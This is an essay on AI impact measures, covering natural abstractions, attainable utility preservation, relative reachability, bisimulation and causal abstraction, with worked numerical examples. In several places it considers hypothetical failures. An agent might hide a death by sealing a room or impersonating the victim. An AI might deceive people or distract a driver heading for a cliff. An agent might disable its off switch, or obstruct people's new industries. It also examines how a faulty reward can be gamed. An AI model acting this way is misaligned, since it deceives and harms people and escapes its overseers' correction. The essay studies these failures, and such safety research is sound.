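The theory assumes a given division into parts, and a different division can produce different latents. Suppose two beads lie on a wire, and their midpoint is equally likely to be 10 centimetres to the left or right of a mark. The first bead is equally likely to be 1 centimetre to the left or right of the midpoint, independently of where the midpoint is, and the second bead is the same distance on the other side.

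If the first bead is 11 centimetres to the right of the mark, the second must be 9 centimetres to the right. Each bead's position determines the other's, so the natural latent over the two positions contains all 2 bits of information about them. But one could also describe the beads completely by their midpoint and which bead is on the left. These two facts are independent, so the natural latent over them is empty. Physicists often use midpoints of this kind.

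The best reply is that some descriptions fit physics better than others. Each bead is in one place and interacts with its surroundings there, while the midpoint depends on two places. Requiring every part to be a region of space would rule out the description that uses the midpoint, along with most grue-like variables that combine distant objects. But it doesn't settle how large the regions should be or how long to wait between observations, and soap bubbles count again if the interval is five seconds instead of an hour.

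The theory also doesn't account for how hard information is to extract. Two variables count as equivalent if each determines the other, even if working one out from the other would take longer than the age of the universe. A commenter on *What is Abstraction?* asked whether an encrypted summary would still be an abstraction, and Wentworth replied that he had generally assumed unlimited computing power. Suppose an agent encrypts every copy of a hospital's records and discards the key. Someone with unlimited computing power could still recover the text, so under the theory the latent "what the records say" hasn't changed, even though the hospital can no longer read them. A version that included computing limits might fix this, and Wentworth expected it to look similar to the present one.

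### A death in a sealed place

Suppose a man lives alone in a sealed bunker, and nobody outside knows he is there. A robot shuts off his air. If the parts are all outside the bunker, none of them carries information about whether he is alive, and the robot's impact is zero.

Inside the bunker, whether the man is alive is an excellent natural latent, because his pulse, breathing and temperature all reveal it and it persists from one hour to the next. A measure that included small regions everywhere would count his death, but it would also count the death of a beetle in the bunker wall, which shows up in the same way on a smaller scale. No choice of distance would let the measure count every person's death without also counting some beetles' deaths.

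Most deaths have effects at a distance, because other people miss the person who died. A measure that relied on those effects would give an agent a reason to hide them. The robot could reduce its penalty by sealing the room first, or by sending messages in the dead man's name.

### A house with two antennas

Filan raised a different problem, that the information preserved over a distance can depend on direction. He imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Blankets drawn outward along each beam preserve what that beam carries, so a death in the house would register only along the heart-rate beam.

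Wentworth agreed that different directions can give different abstractions. He said newer versions of the theory drop the blankets and look for any region that shares a lot of information with the house. Each broadcast is then an abstraction that belongs to its own beam, just as a gear's rotation speed belongs to the gear. An impact measure would therefore keep a separate latent for each such region, so that it includes the heart rates even though most of the surrounding air carries no information about them.

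A rival theory, Sam Eisenstat's *condensation* (2025), builds this into its basic definition. *Condensation*, a review of the theory, describes the theory's goals as similar to Wentworth's. Condensation allows a separate latent for every group of parts, instead of one latent over all the parts. *Condensation and relevance* contrasts this with ordinary compression, which mixes all the information together, whereas condensation sorts it so that answering a typical question takes only a small piece.

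To score a set of latents, one picks any group of observations and adds up the information in all the latents that affect at least one of them. This total can't be less than the information in that group of observations. The set is perfect if the two amounts are equal for every group.

Suppose a flat has two thermometers in the kitchen and two in the bedroom. Each thermometer shows exactly whether the weather is warm or cold and whether the heating in its room is on. The weather, the kitchen heating and the bedroom heating are independent coin flips, worth 1 bit each. The four thermometers have no natural latent. It would have to be readable from each of them, so it could contain only the weather, but the two kitchen thermometers would still share information about the kitchen heating once the weather was known.

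Condensation uses three latents, one each for the weather, the kitchen heating and the bedroom heating. A kitchen thermometer carries 2 bits, and the latents that affect it also add up to 2 bits. A kitchen thermometer and a bedroom thermometer together carry 3 bits, and so do their latents. A single latent combining all three facts would hold 3 bits, 1 more than a kitchen thermometer carries.

*Elementary condensation* summarises the theory's main claim as roughly that agents who divide the data well enough will agree on what the concepts are. The agreement is looser than this suggests. In the flat, one could replace "the kitchen heating is on" with "the kitchen heating suits the weather" (on when it is cold, off when it is warm) without changing the scores. Two agents with perfect sets must agree on what the weather and kitchen latents reveal together, but they may disagree about the kitchen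 latent alone. An impact measure would still need some way to choose between the two versions, because a change in the weather alters the second even if nobody touches the heating.

### Mathematics, rings and sand

Wentworth told Filan that his theory doesn't yet cover mathematical abstractions. The theory defines an abstraction by which facts are independent once others are known, and mathematical truths don't vary the way coin flips and temperatures do. He regards mathematical concepts as clear cases of natural abstractions, so the theory is incomplete by his own standard. This gap matters less for an impact measure, because no action can change a theorem. An agent can change which theorems people know, but the theory applies to that knowledge because it exists in books and people's heads.

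Things that matter to only a few people are harder to include. A commenter on *What is Abstraction?* imagined two friends who want as many DNA sequences as possible to have a property that is useless to almost everyone else. The only way to check for the property is to run each sequence through a scrambling formula and see whether the result is a prime number. Wentworth agreed that such concepts exist but considered them less important than they seem, because natural abstractions are useful for a far wider range of goals.

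That is a reasonable answer for a theory of concepts, but an impact measure also has to protect what only a few people value. Suppose a robot tidying a house swaps a woman's wedding ring for an identical one from a shop. Which ring is hers has almost no effect on anything else, but she would mind the swap very much.

The measure also counts changes that nobody minds. The billion tonnes of sand on an empty seabed stay where they are for years, and a sample from almost any part of the area would show whether an agent had moved them. Their position is therefore a natural variable by every test in the theory, and moving them scores about 1. Wentworth hypothesizes that people's concepts are mostly natural abstractions, but this doesn't imply that people care about most natural abstractions. He expects the theory to make human values easier to learn by greatly narrowing the list of things people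 might care about, though someone would still have to choose from that list.

People also want some natural variables to change. Wentworth thought that getting an AI not to disrupt the rest of the world was relatively tractable, but he doubted such an AI would be very useful. In his example, people ask for an exotic material that takes enormous amounts of energy to make. A low-impact AI would make as little of it as possible. If people then wanted to build new industries with it, the AI would try to stop them, because those industries would change the world far more than making the material did.

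## Measuring impact by what agents can still achieve

The measures so far all compare two descriptions of the world, whether in atoms, hand-picked variables or natural latents. Alex Turner came to think this was the wrong comparison. In his view, an event has an impact on someone if it changes how well they can get what they want. He calls this attainable utility theory. An agent's *attainable utility* for a goal is how well it could achieve that goal from its present situation.

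### Impact on someone

Turner's 2019 essay *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* tests a rule he once believed, that impact is a change in the identities of objects, such as a vase becoming a heap of shards. The exceptions he found include losing one's keys, being locked in a room, failing a crucial exam, going blind and swallowing a pill that makes murder seem acceptable. In each case, nearly every object keeps its identity, but the person affected would call the impact large. The state of the world can also change enormously without mattering to anyone, as when stars that nobody will ever be able to reach are jumbled.

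He also argues that people don't judge impact from a detailed description of the world. If they did, he reasons, a new description should unsettle their judgement, but someone who receives a $20,000 bonus finds it just as important after learning that matter is made of quarks. He did lose his own ability to tell what was a big deal during a period when he doubted whether anything had value.

Turner grants that an event can have an impact only if something differs physically. He also grants that an agent's ontology must be able to represent what the agent cares about, so an ontology that treats the whole world as a single state would fail. His theory therefore still needs an abstraction map, though it allows many different ones.

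Readers of a companion essay, *Attainable Utility Theory*, questioned whether this is what people mean by impact. One pointed out that a taxi driver's plans change completely when a passenger names an address. Turner answered that the driver has learned something but can earn a living as well as before, so there is no impact in Turner's sense. Another reader imagined the destruction of a distant planet whose joys and sufferings exactly cancel out, and thought it would still feel like a big deal. Turner said it wouldn't feel that way to him. When a third reader complained that the theory seemed tautological, Turner agreed, but said that earlier work on impact had mostly overlooked the tautology.

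The theory is more useful as a guide to design than as an account of what people feel. Turner separates impacts that depend on one's particular goals from those that matter to almost any agent. Turning all the pebbles on a planet to obsidian would be a catastrophe only for creatures that value pebbles. An asteroid strike would be a catastrophe for nearly everyone living there, including those creatures, since they can't collect pebbles if they are dead. This suggests that a designer who doesn't know what people value could still check how an action affects many different goals.

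### Two penalties with the same form

Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability measure checks how easily the agent can get to every possible state. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣᴺ]

where π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor. If γᵣ is 1, the reachability is *undiscounted* and equals the highest probability with which the agent can ever get to y. The deviation of the actual state s from the baseline state s′ is then

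d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where the sum runs over all |S| states x. This is the average loss of reachability, and gains don't offset losses.

The room with a vase and a door has four states. With undiscounted reachability, opening the door scores 0, because the robot can close it again. Breaking the vase scores 0.5, because the two states with an intact vase can no longer be reached. If γᵣ is 0.99, opening the door scores about 0.005, because some states are now a step further away.

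Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with a set of auxiliary rewards, which the agent uses only to compute its penalty. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of type i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that reward as well as possible. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses

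Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and gives the agent the reward

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight. The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by the same number makes no difference.

Suppose the auxiliary rewards are for keeping the vase intact and for standing at a window, and the robot has reached the point where its two routes split. If it does nothing, it can still get 10 of the first reward and 8 of the second. If it walks through the vase, it can get 0 and 8, and if it steps around the vase, it can get 10 and 7. The penalties are 10 and 1, and the scale is 18. With λ = 0.1 and counting only this step, the direct route drops from 0.95 to about 0.89 and the detour from 0.93 to about 0.92, so the robot takes the detour.

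The penalty covers gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards. Suppose someone would switch the agent off if it did nothing. Avoiding the shutdown would count as a gain, because the agent would keep an ability it would otherwise lose. A penalty for losses alone would therefore give it no reason to accept being switched off. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages useful changes.

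Delayed effects are a problem for this penalty too. An agent that disables its off switch now may be able to achieve almost the same things as one that waits a step, because the waiting agent could still disable the switch on the next step. Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1 for this case. Comparing staying on with being shut down would instead give 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 with their discount factor of 0.996. They therefore compare imagined futures in which the agent then does nothing, as Krakovna and colleagues do.

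Krakovna and colleagues showed that both measures have the form

d(s; s′) = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

where x ranges over sources of value, Vₓ(s) is how much of x the agent can attain from s, wₓ is a weight, and f says which differences count.

| | Sources of value x | Vₓ(s) | wₓ | f(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | All states | Reachability of x from s | 1 / number of states | max(d, 0) |
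| Attainable utility | Auxiliary rewards | Most reward of type x attainable from s | 1 / number of rewards | \|d\| |

A designer can mix these choices. For example, the penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* averages over several reward functions but counts only losses. Relative reachability is roughly a special case of attainable utility with one auxiliary reward per state, where each reward is 1 for reaching its state and 0 otherwise.

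Turner and colleagues describe their penalty as a distance in a space where each dimension is one attainable utility. Attainable utilities are therefore another list of features, and the set of auxiliary rewards defines another abstraction map. Two micro-states belong to the same cell if every auxiliary reward is equally attainable from both.

A commenter on Turner's essay suggested that people form some of their concepts this way. If a pile of money is fifty steps away, it makes little difference whether it is in front of someone or behind them, so both states fall under "the money is within reach". If the money is on the Moon, moving it to Alpha Centauri changes nothing, because it was already out of reach. These cells depend on who is acting, so the Moon and Alpha Centauri would belong in different cells for someone with a rocket.

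### One vase and many specks of dust

Suppose a room contains one vase and n specks of dust. The vase is either intact or broken, each speck is either undisturbed or disturbed, and none of these changes can be reversed. The room has 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible states. The robot starts with everything intact and undisturbed, so it can reach all of them.

If the robot breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the 2ⁿ states in which the vase is intact. These are half of all states, so the relative reachability score is 0.5. The score is the same if the robot instead disturbs one speck, because it can no longer reach the 2ⁿ states in which that speck is undisturbed.

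The more dust the robot disturbs, the less breaking the vase adds to its score. Disturbing k specks scores 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. If both of the robot's routes disturb ten specks, the detour scores 0.9990 and the direct route, which also breaks the vase, scores 0.9995. No penalty weight makes the robot take the detour. The weight would have to be at least 41 to make up for the 0.02 that the robot loses by taking the detour, but then the detour would carry a penalty of about 41 for a task worth less than 1, and the robot would do nothing.

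Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps using human feedback. Suppose each state with an intact vase counts nine times as much as one with a broken vase. Breaking the vase then scores 0.9. Disturbing a speck of dust removes half the states of each kind, so it still scores 0.5 unless the designer also specifies that the dust doesn't matter.

The table lists the scores for several choices of states and rewards, with n = 10. Each reward is 1 while its object stays unchanged.

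| Sources of value | Break the vase | Disturb one speck |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 states, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All 2,048 states, intact vase weighted 9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| One reward for the vase and one for each speck | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Two cells, "vase intact" and "vase broken" | 0.5 | 0 |
| One reward, for the vase | 1 | 0 |

Only the last two choices single out the vase, and in both of them the designer has left out the dust beforehand.

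If the robot could put each speck back, disturbing it would score 0, so undiscounted reachability ignores some trivial changes without anyone having to specify them. But many trivial changes in the real world can't be reversed. Krakovna noted that in a chaotic world even doing nothing is irreversible, since no later state exactly matches an earlier one. She thought measures of options could still work if they used the right goals. For example, a reward for having vases around still makes sense when every possible future differs in its details, and breaking a vase still makes that reward harder to get.

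### Random goals

Designers who don't know the right goals could use random ones. Turner and colleagues did this in small grid worlds, where as few as five random rewards were enough to prevent side effects. But the states of those worlds were already short lists of things like crates and people.

Krakovna worried that air molecules would dominate the score specifically when the rewards were random. With random rewards over detailed states, she expected the agent to mostly preserve its ability to produce particular arrangements of air.

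The room with ten specks shows the problem on a small scale. Suppose each of its 2,048 states has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the robot can go to the best state it can reach and stay there. Breaking the vase puts the best state out of reach for half of these random goals, because the vase is intact in half of the states. Disturbing any one speck also puts the best state out of reach for half of the goals. The average loss is about 0.0005 in both cases, because the robot can nearly always reach another state almost as good.

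Random goals are much better at detecting a change in the robot's power. If someone switches the robot off, so that the room stays in its starting state, the average attainable reward falls from nearly 1 to 0.5, about 1,000 times the change from breaking the vase. An action that greatly extends what an AI can do affects almost any goal, even a silly one, so Turner hopes that random goals will be enough to stop a capable AI from gaining too much power.

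Turner also objected that Krakovna had misunderstood the proposal. The version he intended for the real world would base rewards on what the agent observes, not on states of the world, so the arrangement of air molecules alone wouldn't affect its behaviour. In his example, someone can either have part of a wall permanently painted yellow or ravage everything around them. Under relative reachability, the paint may count as worse, because states with a clean wall can no longer be reached while the other choice remains available. But the paint hardly affects the agent's ability to achieve a goal that penalises yellow pixels, because the agent can look elsewhere.

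But an agent can look away from a broken vase as easily as from a yellow wall. Rewards for observations also bring their own abstraction map, since states that look the same to the agent's sensors fall into the same cell. A participant in the discussion added that relative reachability could have the same advantage if one first described the states by a few features.

Krakovna later worked out when these measures would give the same score under different descriptions of the world. The starting point is the coarsest description that still separates any two states people value differently. If people care whether there is a vase but not what colour it is, this description has a cell for "vase" but not for "green vase". A reward defined over these cells keeps its values when a finer description adds colour, but a random reward over the finer description would usually treat green and blue vases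 differently, so the measured impact would change.

She concluded that attainable utility is independent of the description only if one starts from this coarsest description. The same holds for a version of relative reachability based on whether the agent can reach any state in a set, such as all the states that contain a vase. In both cases, the designer must already know which differences people care about, the same information an agent would need according to the argument about value-laden categories.

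### Does averaging over goals find natural abstractions?

Daniel Filan asked John Wentworth in their AXRP interview whether Turner's method was related to natural abstractions. Wentworth thought the link was fairly direct, because averaging over many utility functions would pick out the natural abstractions. If so, designers wouldn't have to choose the variables after all. He gave the argument in a few sentences of conversation, not as a theorem, and it can be set out like this:

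1. Only a little of the information about any part of the world travels far.
2. An agent trying to influence distant things will mainly care about the information that reaches them.
3. In a large world, most things are far away.
4. Most utility functions are therefore mostly about distant things.
5. An average over many utility functions therefore mainly reflects the information that travels far, which is what natural abstractions consist of.

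The first premise is the idea behind the telephone theorem. The second partly answers Krakovna's worry about air. A robot can't predict how stirring the air in one room will rearrange the molecules across town, so a reward for a particular arrangement there is as hard to get after stirring as before. Such rewards add almost nothing to the average. Dust and paint are different, because they stay where they are and a robot can arrange them deliberately.

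The third premise is hard to dispute, but the fourth follows from it only with some assumption about how to weight the utility functions. For example, suppose an agent is on a very large grid and there is one goal for each square, which is to reach it. There are 4d squares exactly d steps from the agent, so if all the goals count equally, most of them are about distant squares. But if the agent discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per step, it can attain only γᵈ of a reward d steps away. Weighted by these amounts, the average distance of a goal is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) steps, which is 499 for γ = 0.996, 19 for γ = 0.9 and 3 for γ = 0.5.

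Another common choice is to give simpler goals more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit needed to describe a goal. Suppose a goal about the agent's surroundings needs no bits to specify a location, while a goal about any one of a million distant places needs 20. Each distant place then gets about a millionth of the weight of the surroundings, so all the distant places together get about as much weight as the surroundings alone. Whether "most utility functions" are mostly about distant things therefore depends on the choice of weighting, which neither physics nor the theory of abstraction determines.

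Even if the fourth premise is true, the average may not protect the vase. Suppose a building has 1,000 rooms with a vase in each, and a separate auxiliary reward for keeping each vase intact. A robot that breaks one vase changes the average by 0.001. If it takes control of a machine that could smash or protect all the other vases, it may change the average by almost 1. The information that matters to distant goals concerns things like the machine, energy, money and vehicles. These may well be natural abstractions, but they are a small subset of natural abstractions that doesn't include a vase only its owner cares about.

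Wentworth was thinking of Turner's approach when he said that keeping an AI from disrupting the rest of the world is relatively tractable. The example is consistent with his claim if the disruption requires a lot of power.

### Preserving what people can attain, or what they think they can

One might instead try to preserve people's attainable utility directly. In a comment on Turner's essay, Wentworth raised the difficulty that a person's utility function takes its inputs from their model of the world, not from the world itself, and some things in the model may not exist. His example was people who believe in ghosts and want the ghosts to be happy.

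An AI could try to preserve E[u(X)], the utility that people expect to be able to attain, but this gives it a reason to deceive them. Their attainable expected utility is high as long as they can convince themselves that many ghosts are happy, even though there are no ghosts. The AI could instead try to preserve u(X), the utility that people can actually attain. But then someone has to specify which real-world actions make it easier or harder for a nonexistent ghost to be happy.

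The same gap exists for real things. If the woman in the wedding-ring example never finds out about the swap, her expected utility doesn't change, though she no longer has what she wants. To notice the loss, the AI would have to work out what her idea of "my ring" refers to in its own model of the world, which may differ greatly from hers.

Turner agreed and added a worse case, in which an AI realises that a driver is about to notice that the car is heading for a cliff. Noticing would sharply lower the driver's estimate of what they can attain, so an AI that preserves that estimate has a reason to distract the driver.

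He concluded that the formal theory wasn't yet good enough to use as an AI's explicit goal. Attainable utility preservation is meant to avoid this problem by penalising the AI for changes in its own power. Such an AI may not care whether people get what they want, but it would have little reason to gain the power to stop them.

This avoids the ghosts, because the agent computes the penalty from its own rewards and predictions. But *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on training neural networks to care for others, points out that the penalty then protects the agent's options and not other people's. Being locked in a room, one of Turner's examples of a large impact, shows the difference. If a robot locks someone in and keeps the key, that person can do almost nothing they want, but the robot has lost no options, since it can open the door at any time. The penalty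 would increase only if some auxiliary reward depended on that person being free to act.

### When the auxiliary rewards are slightly wrong

Another commenter on Turner's essay objected that an AI would need detailed knowledge of people's values and ontology to work out its impact on them. Filan had raised a similar objection to impact measures in general. The commenter couldn't see what attainable utility would add to value learning once an AI had that knowledge.

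A third person replied that an AI maximising a slightly wrong utility function may cause a catastrophe, whereas slightly wrong auxiliary rewards would probably do much less harm. Turner agreed but added that the approach he found most promising wouldn't need value learning.

To see why the errors differ, suppose a reward meant to count the vases in a room also counts photographs of vases, and the robot could print 1,000 such photographs. The robot fills the room with photographs if this reward is its goal, but earns nothing for printing them if the reward is only auxiliary.

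The faulty reward can still make the penalty ineffective. With a correct count, breaking the only vase lowers the best attainable count from 1 to 0, a scaled penalty of 1. With the faulty count, it lowers the best attainable count from 1,001 to 1,000, a scaled penalty of about 0.001. With λ = 0.1, the direct route is then worth almost 0.95 to the robot, so it breaks the vase. Attainable utility depends on the best result the agent could get, so if there is any easy way to satisfy an auxiliary reward, the agent incurs little penalty for destroying what the reward was meant to track.

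The reply is therefore right that errors in auxiliary rewards are less dangerous than errors in a goal, but the vase is safe only if at least one reward depends on it and the agent has no easy substitute for it. Mathematical guarantees don't by themselves ensure that such a reward is included. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which concerns agents that accept correction and shutdown, includes a penalty term of this kind. Its proofs require diverse auxiliary utilities but no particular ones. Its examples are keeping shutdown possible and preserving the power supply, which suit the paper's purpose, but a robot could satisfy both and still break every vase.

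## Testing whether a coarse variable is well defined

Choosing the variables or auxiliary rewards for an impact measure also means choosing which details to discard. This can go wrong even if the chosen variables matter to people, because the discarded details may affect how those variables change. For example, a model that records only whether a vase is intact can't predict whether it will still be intact in the morning if that depends on a draught from an open door.

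Researchers in two fields have worked out when it is safe to discard details. In reinforcement learning, *state abstraction* merges states of a Markov decision process. In causal inference, *causal abstraction* replaces a detailed causal model with a coarse one that is consistent with it about the effects of interventions.

### Merging states with the same consequences

The strictest common rule for merging states is *bisimulation*. Two states s and s′ may share a group only if, for every action a,

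r(s, a) = r(s′, a)

P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a) for every group C

For each action, two states in the same group must give the same reward and the same chance of reaching each group. *Bisimulation* usually refers to the coarsest grouping that satisfies both conditions. The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) also calls it model-irrelevance abstraction.

Although the definition refers to the groups it defines, one can find them by repeated splitting. One starts with all the states in a single group and splits it wherever rewards differ. One then keeps splitting any group whose members have different chances of reaching some other group, until no more splits are needed.

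Suppose the robot's only reward is 1 for each step that begins with the vase intact. The robot can open the door, close it, break the vase or wait. While the door is open, a draught knocks the vase over with probability 0.001 per step. The rewards split the four states into two groups, "intact" and "broken". The "intact" group then splits in two, making three groups in total, because the draught can knock the vase over only when the door is open. The two states with a broken vase stay together because the robot cannot restore the vase whether the door is open or closed.

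We didn't have to specify that the door matters. The procedure keeps the door because the door affects the vase, and ignores the door once the vase is broken. If we add ten specks of dust that affect neither the vase nor the door, the room has 4,096 states but still only three groups. An impact measure needs an abstraction map that separates relevant details from irrelevant ones in this way, at least once someone has chosen to track the vase.

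### Measuring how different two states are

Exact bisimulation is fragile. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012, first presented in 2004) point out that the probabilities in a model usually come from experiments or estimates, and that a tiny change in one of them can separate two states that had been in the same group. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) add that exact merging doesn't help in environments where no two situations are exactly alike. In a real room, for example, each arrangement of the air might give the vase a slightly different chance of falling.

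Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no rule with a distance. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ, one version is

d(s, s′) = max over a of [(1 − γ) · |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ · T(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a))]

where T is the Kantorovich distance between the two distributions over next states. One can think of each distribution as a set of piles of earth, one pile per state. T is the lowest cost of rearranging one set of piles into the other, if moving a unit of earth from state x to state y costs d(x, y). This definition also refers to itself, so one starts with every distance at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the distances settle. Two states end up at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

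The distance limits how much the best attainable value V* can differ between two states:

|V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′) / (1 − γ)

In the draughty room with γ = 0.9, the distance between "intact, door open" and "intact, door closed" is about 0.0089, so their values can differ by at most 0.089. If the robot could only wait, the values would be 9.911 with the door open and 10 with it closed, a difference of exactly 0.089. Because the robot can close the door, the true difference is only 0.009. The bound can be much larger than the true difference because the distance is based on the worst action at each step, while the robot would choose the best one.

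A designer can choose a tolerance and merge states whose distance is below it. This handles the air, but it can hide rare accidents. With a tolerance of 0.01, the open-door and closed-door states merge, and a penalty computed on the merged model doesn't count leaving the door open in a draught.

Later work has extended the method in ways that matter for impact measures. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) defines similar distances for continuous states, such as the positions of atoms. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) bounds the difference in value between states of two separate models, so one could use it to compare a full model of the room with a merged one. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives bounds for undiscounted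 total rewards, which may suit measures based on undiscounted reachability.

### When merging leaves the penalty unchanged

The attainable utility penalty sums |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| over the auxiliary rewards. Each term measures how much an action changes the auxiliary reward the agent can expect, compared with doing nothing. If a merging of states satisfies the two bisimulation conditions for every auxiliary reward, the penalty is exactly the same in the merged model as in the full one.

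To see why, consider value iteration, a standard way to compute the best attainable values. It starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeatedly applies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(C | s, a) · V(C)

where the sum runs over the groups C, and V is the highest Q over all actions from the previous round. At the start, all the states in a group have the same value. If they still do after some number of rounds, the next round gives them the same Q for every action, because they have the same rewards and the same chances of reaching each group. They therefore have the same value after every round, and the merged model produces the same numbers as the full model.

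This holds for every action, including doing nothing, so each term of the penalty stays the same. The scale that Turner and colleagues divide by also stays the same, because it is built from these values. Delayed effects don't cause a problem either, because comparing two imagined futures in which the agent does nothing requires only the chances of reaching each group, and the merging preserves those.

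If two states are merely close, the distance d between them limits the difference in Q for each action, just as it limits the difference in V*. The penalty contains two Q-values per auxiliary reward, so the unscaled penalties for the same action in the two states can differ by at most 2d/(1 − γ) for each reward. With Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996, a distance of 0.001 allows an error of up to 0.5 per reward, on values that can be as large as 250.

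Some ways of merging states are good enough for choosing actions but not for measuring impact. Walsh, Li and Littman compared five kinds of merging in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006) and summarise them in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Bisimulation is the strictest. A looser kind preserves the best attainable value of every action, and a still looser one preserves only the best action and its value. All three lead to the best behaviour when an agent plans on the merged model.

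The impact penalty depends on the values of the agent's chosen action and of doing nothing, neither of which has to be the best action for earning an auxiliary reward. Merging states in a way that preserves only the best action can therefore change the penalty. In Walsh and colleagues' example, an agent in a grid world can change a colour, which earns less reward the higher the colour's current number is. The agent can ignore the colour when choosing the best action, but needs it to calculate the value of every action.

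### The merging depends on the rewards

The result above assumes someone has already chosen the auxiliary rewards, and the coarsest permitted merging depends heavily on that choice. For example, the earlier room has one vase, ten specks of dust and 2,048 states. We assume here that there is no draught and that the robot can break the vase, disturb any one speck or do nothing.

| Auxiliary rewards | Groups after merging |
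|---|---|
| The same reward in every state | 1 |
| Vase intact | 2 |
| Vase intact, and one particular speck undisturbed | 4 |
| Number of undisturbed specks | 1,024 |
| A different random reward for each state | 2,048 |

If every state gives the same reward, the whole room becomes one group and no action has any impact. Ferns and colleagues give a similar example with four states, which all merge if the only reward is removed. At the other extreme, giving each detailed state its own random reward prevents any merging. Random auxiliary rewards are therefore a poor way to discover coarse variables, unless someone has already defined the rewards over coarse variables.

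In the fourth row, bisimulation separates states that respond differently to the same action, even though the count of undisturbed specks has only eleven possible values. Suppose only speck 1 has been disturbed in one state and only speck 2 in another, so both counts are nine. If the robot then acts to disturb speck 1, the count stays at nine in the first state and falls to eight in the second, so bisimulation keeps the two states apart. A reward that looks coarse can therefore require all the details that affect it.

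A coarse variable that supports several auxiliary rewards needs at least as much detail as each reward requires on its own. Walsh and colleagues use a similar rule to learn from several tasks at once, keeping a feature if any task makes it relevant. The rule is safe, but a single badly chosen reward can force the variable to include details as fine as the position of every speck of dust.

Finding which states to merge can also take a lot of computation. The procedure that Ferns and colleagues describe takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the cube of the number of states. This is around 10¹¹ for the dusty room, which a computer can manage. A real room has far too many micro-states for the procedure, so an agent would have to start from a description that was already fairly coarse.

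### Intervening on a coarse variable

Causal abstraction asks whether a coarse variable gives definite answers about what happens when someone changes it. A *structural causal model* has four parts:

- outside factors that the model doesn't explain, such as the wind
- variables that it does explain, such as whether the door is open and whether the vase is intact
- a function that computes each of these variables from its causes
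- a probability distribution over the outside factors

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the fixed value x and leaves the other functions unchanged. For example, do(door = closed) represents someone holding the door shut regardless of the wind.

A coarse model also needs functions and interventions of its own. Let τ be the abstraction map from detailed values to coarse ones. The main requirement is that

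τ(result of do(x) in the detailed model) = result of do(τ(x)) in the coarse model

If a coarse variable is well defined, intervening and then abstracting should give the same answer as abstracting and then intervening. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022) reviews several definitions that share this idea but differ in what they let a modeller leave out. One lets the modeller select the relevant detailed variables and ignore the rest, while another requires the coarse model to account for every detailed variable and causal link. An impact measure must be able to ignore details such as air and dust, but a definition that allows this doesn't determine which variables to ignore.

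Cholesterol is a common example of a coarse variable that fails the requirement. Blood carries cholesterol in two forms, low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which is thought to raise the risk of heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which is thought to lower it. With invented numbers, let

change in risk = 2 × change in LDL − 1 × change in HDL

and let total cholesterol be LDL + HDL. Suppose a robot cook raises someone's total by 10. If the whole increase is LDL, risk rises by 20. If it is all HDL, risk falls by 10. If a units are LDL and the rest HDL, the change is 3a − 10, which can be anything from −10 to 20 and is zero when a is about 3.3.

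Raising total cholesterol by 10 therefore has no definite effect on risk, so the impact of changing the total is undefined. An impact measure that tracked only the total would give the harmful and the helpful diet the same score. It would also register no impact if a cook replaced 10 units of HDL with 10 units of LDL, which would raise the risk by 30 without changing the total.

### The abstract invariance condition

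Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, use cholesterol to illustrate what they call the *abstract invariance condition*. Two detailed states may have the same coarse value only if they have the same coarse consequences. For detailed states v₁ and v₂, with F standing for the functions that compute each variable from its causes,

if τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then τ(F(v₁, u)) = τ(F(v₂, u)) for every setting u of the outside factors

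In Xia and Bareinboim's version, LDL and HDL are each either 0 or 1. Someone with an LDL of 1 and an HDL of 0 has a 0.9 chance of heart disease, and someone with the reverse has a 0.1 chance. Both have a total cholesterol of 1, so no single probability of heart disease is right for everyone with that total.

This condition resembles bisimulation without rewards, but the other variables in the coarse model serve much the same purpose as rewards. Total cholesterol would satisfy the condition if the only other variable were the reading on a meter that measures it, but it fails the condition once the model also includes heart disease.

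Replacing the total with the score 2 × LDL − HDL would repair the model, because the score has a definite effect on heart disease. But if a second illness depends on LDL + HDL, a model of both illnesses must include both the score and the total. Together these determine LDL and HDL exactly, so the model is no simpler than one that tracks LDL and HDL separately.

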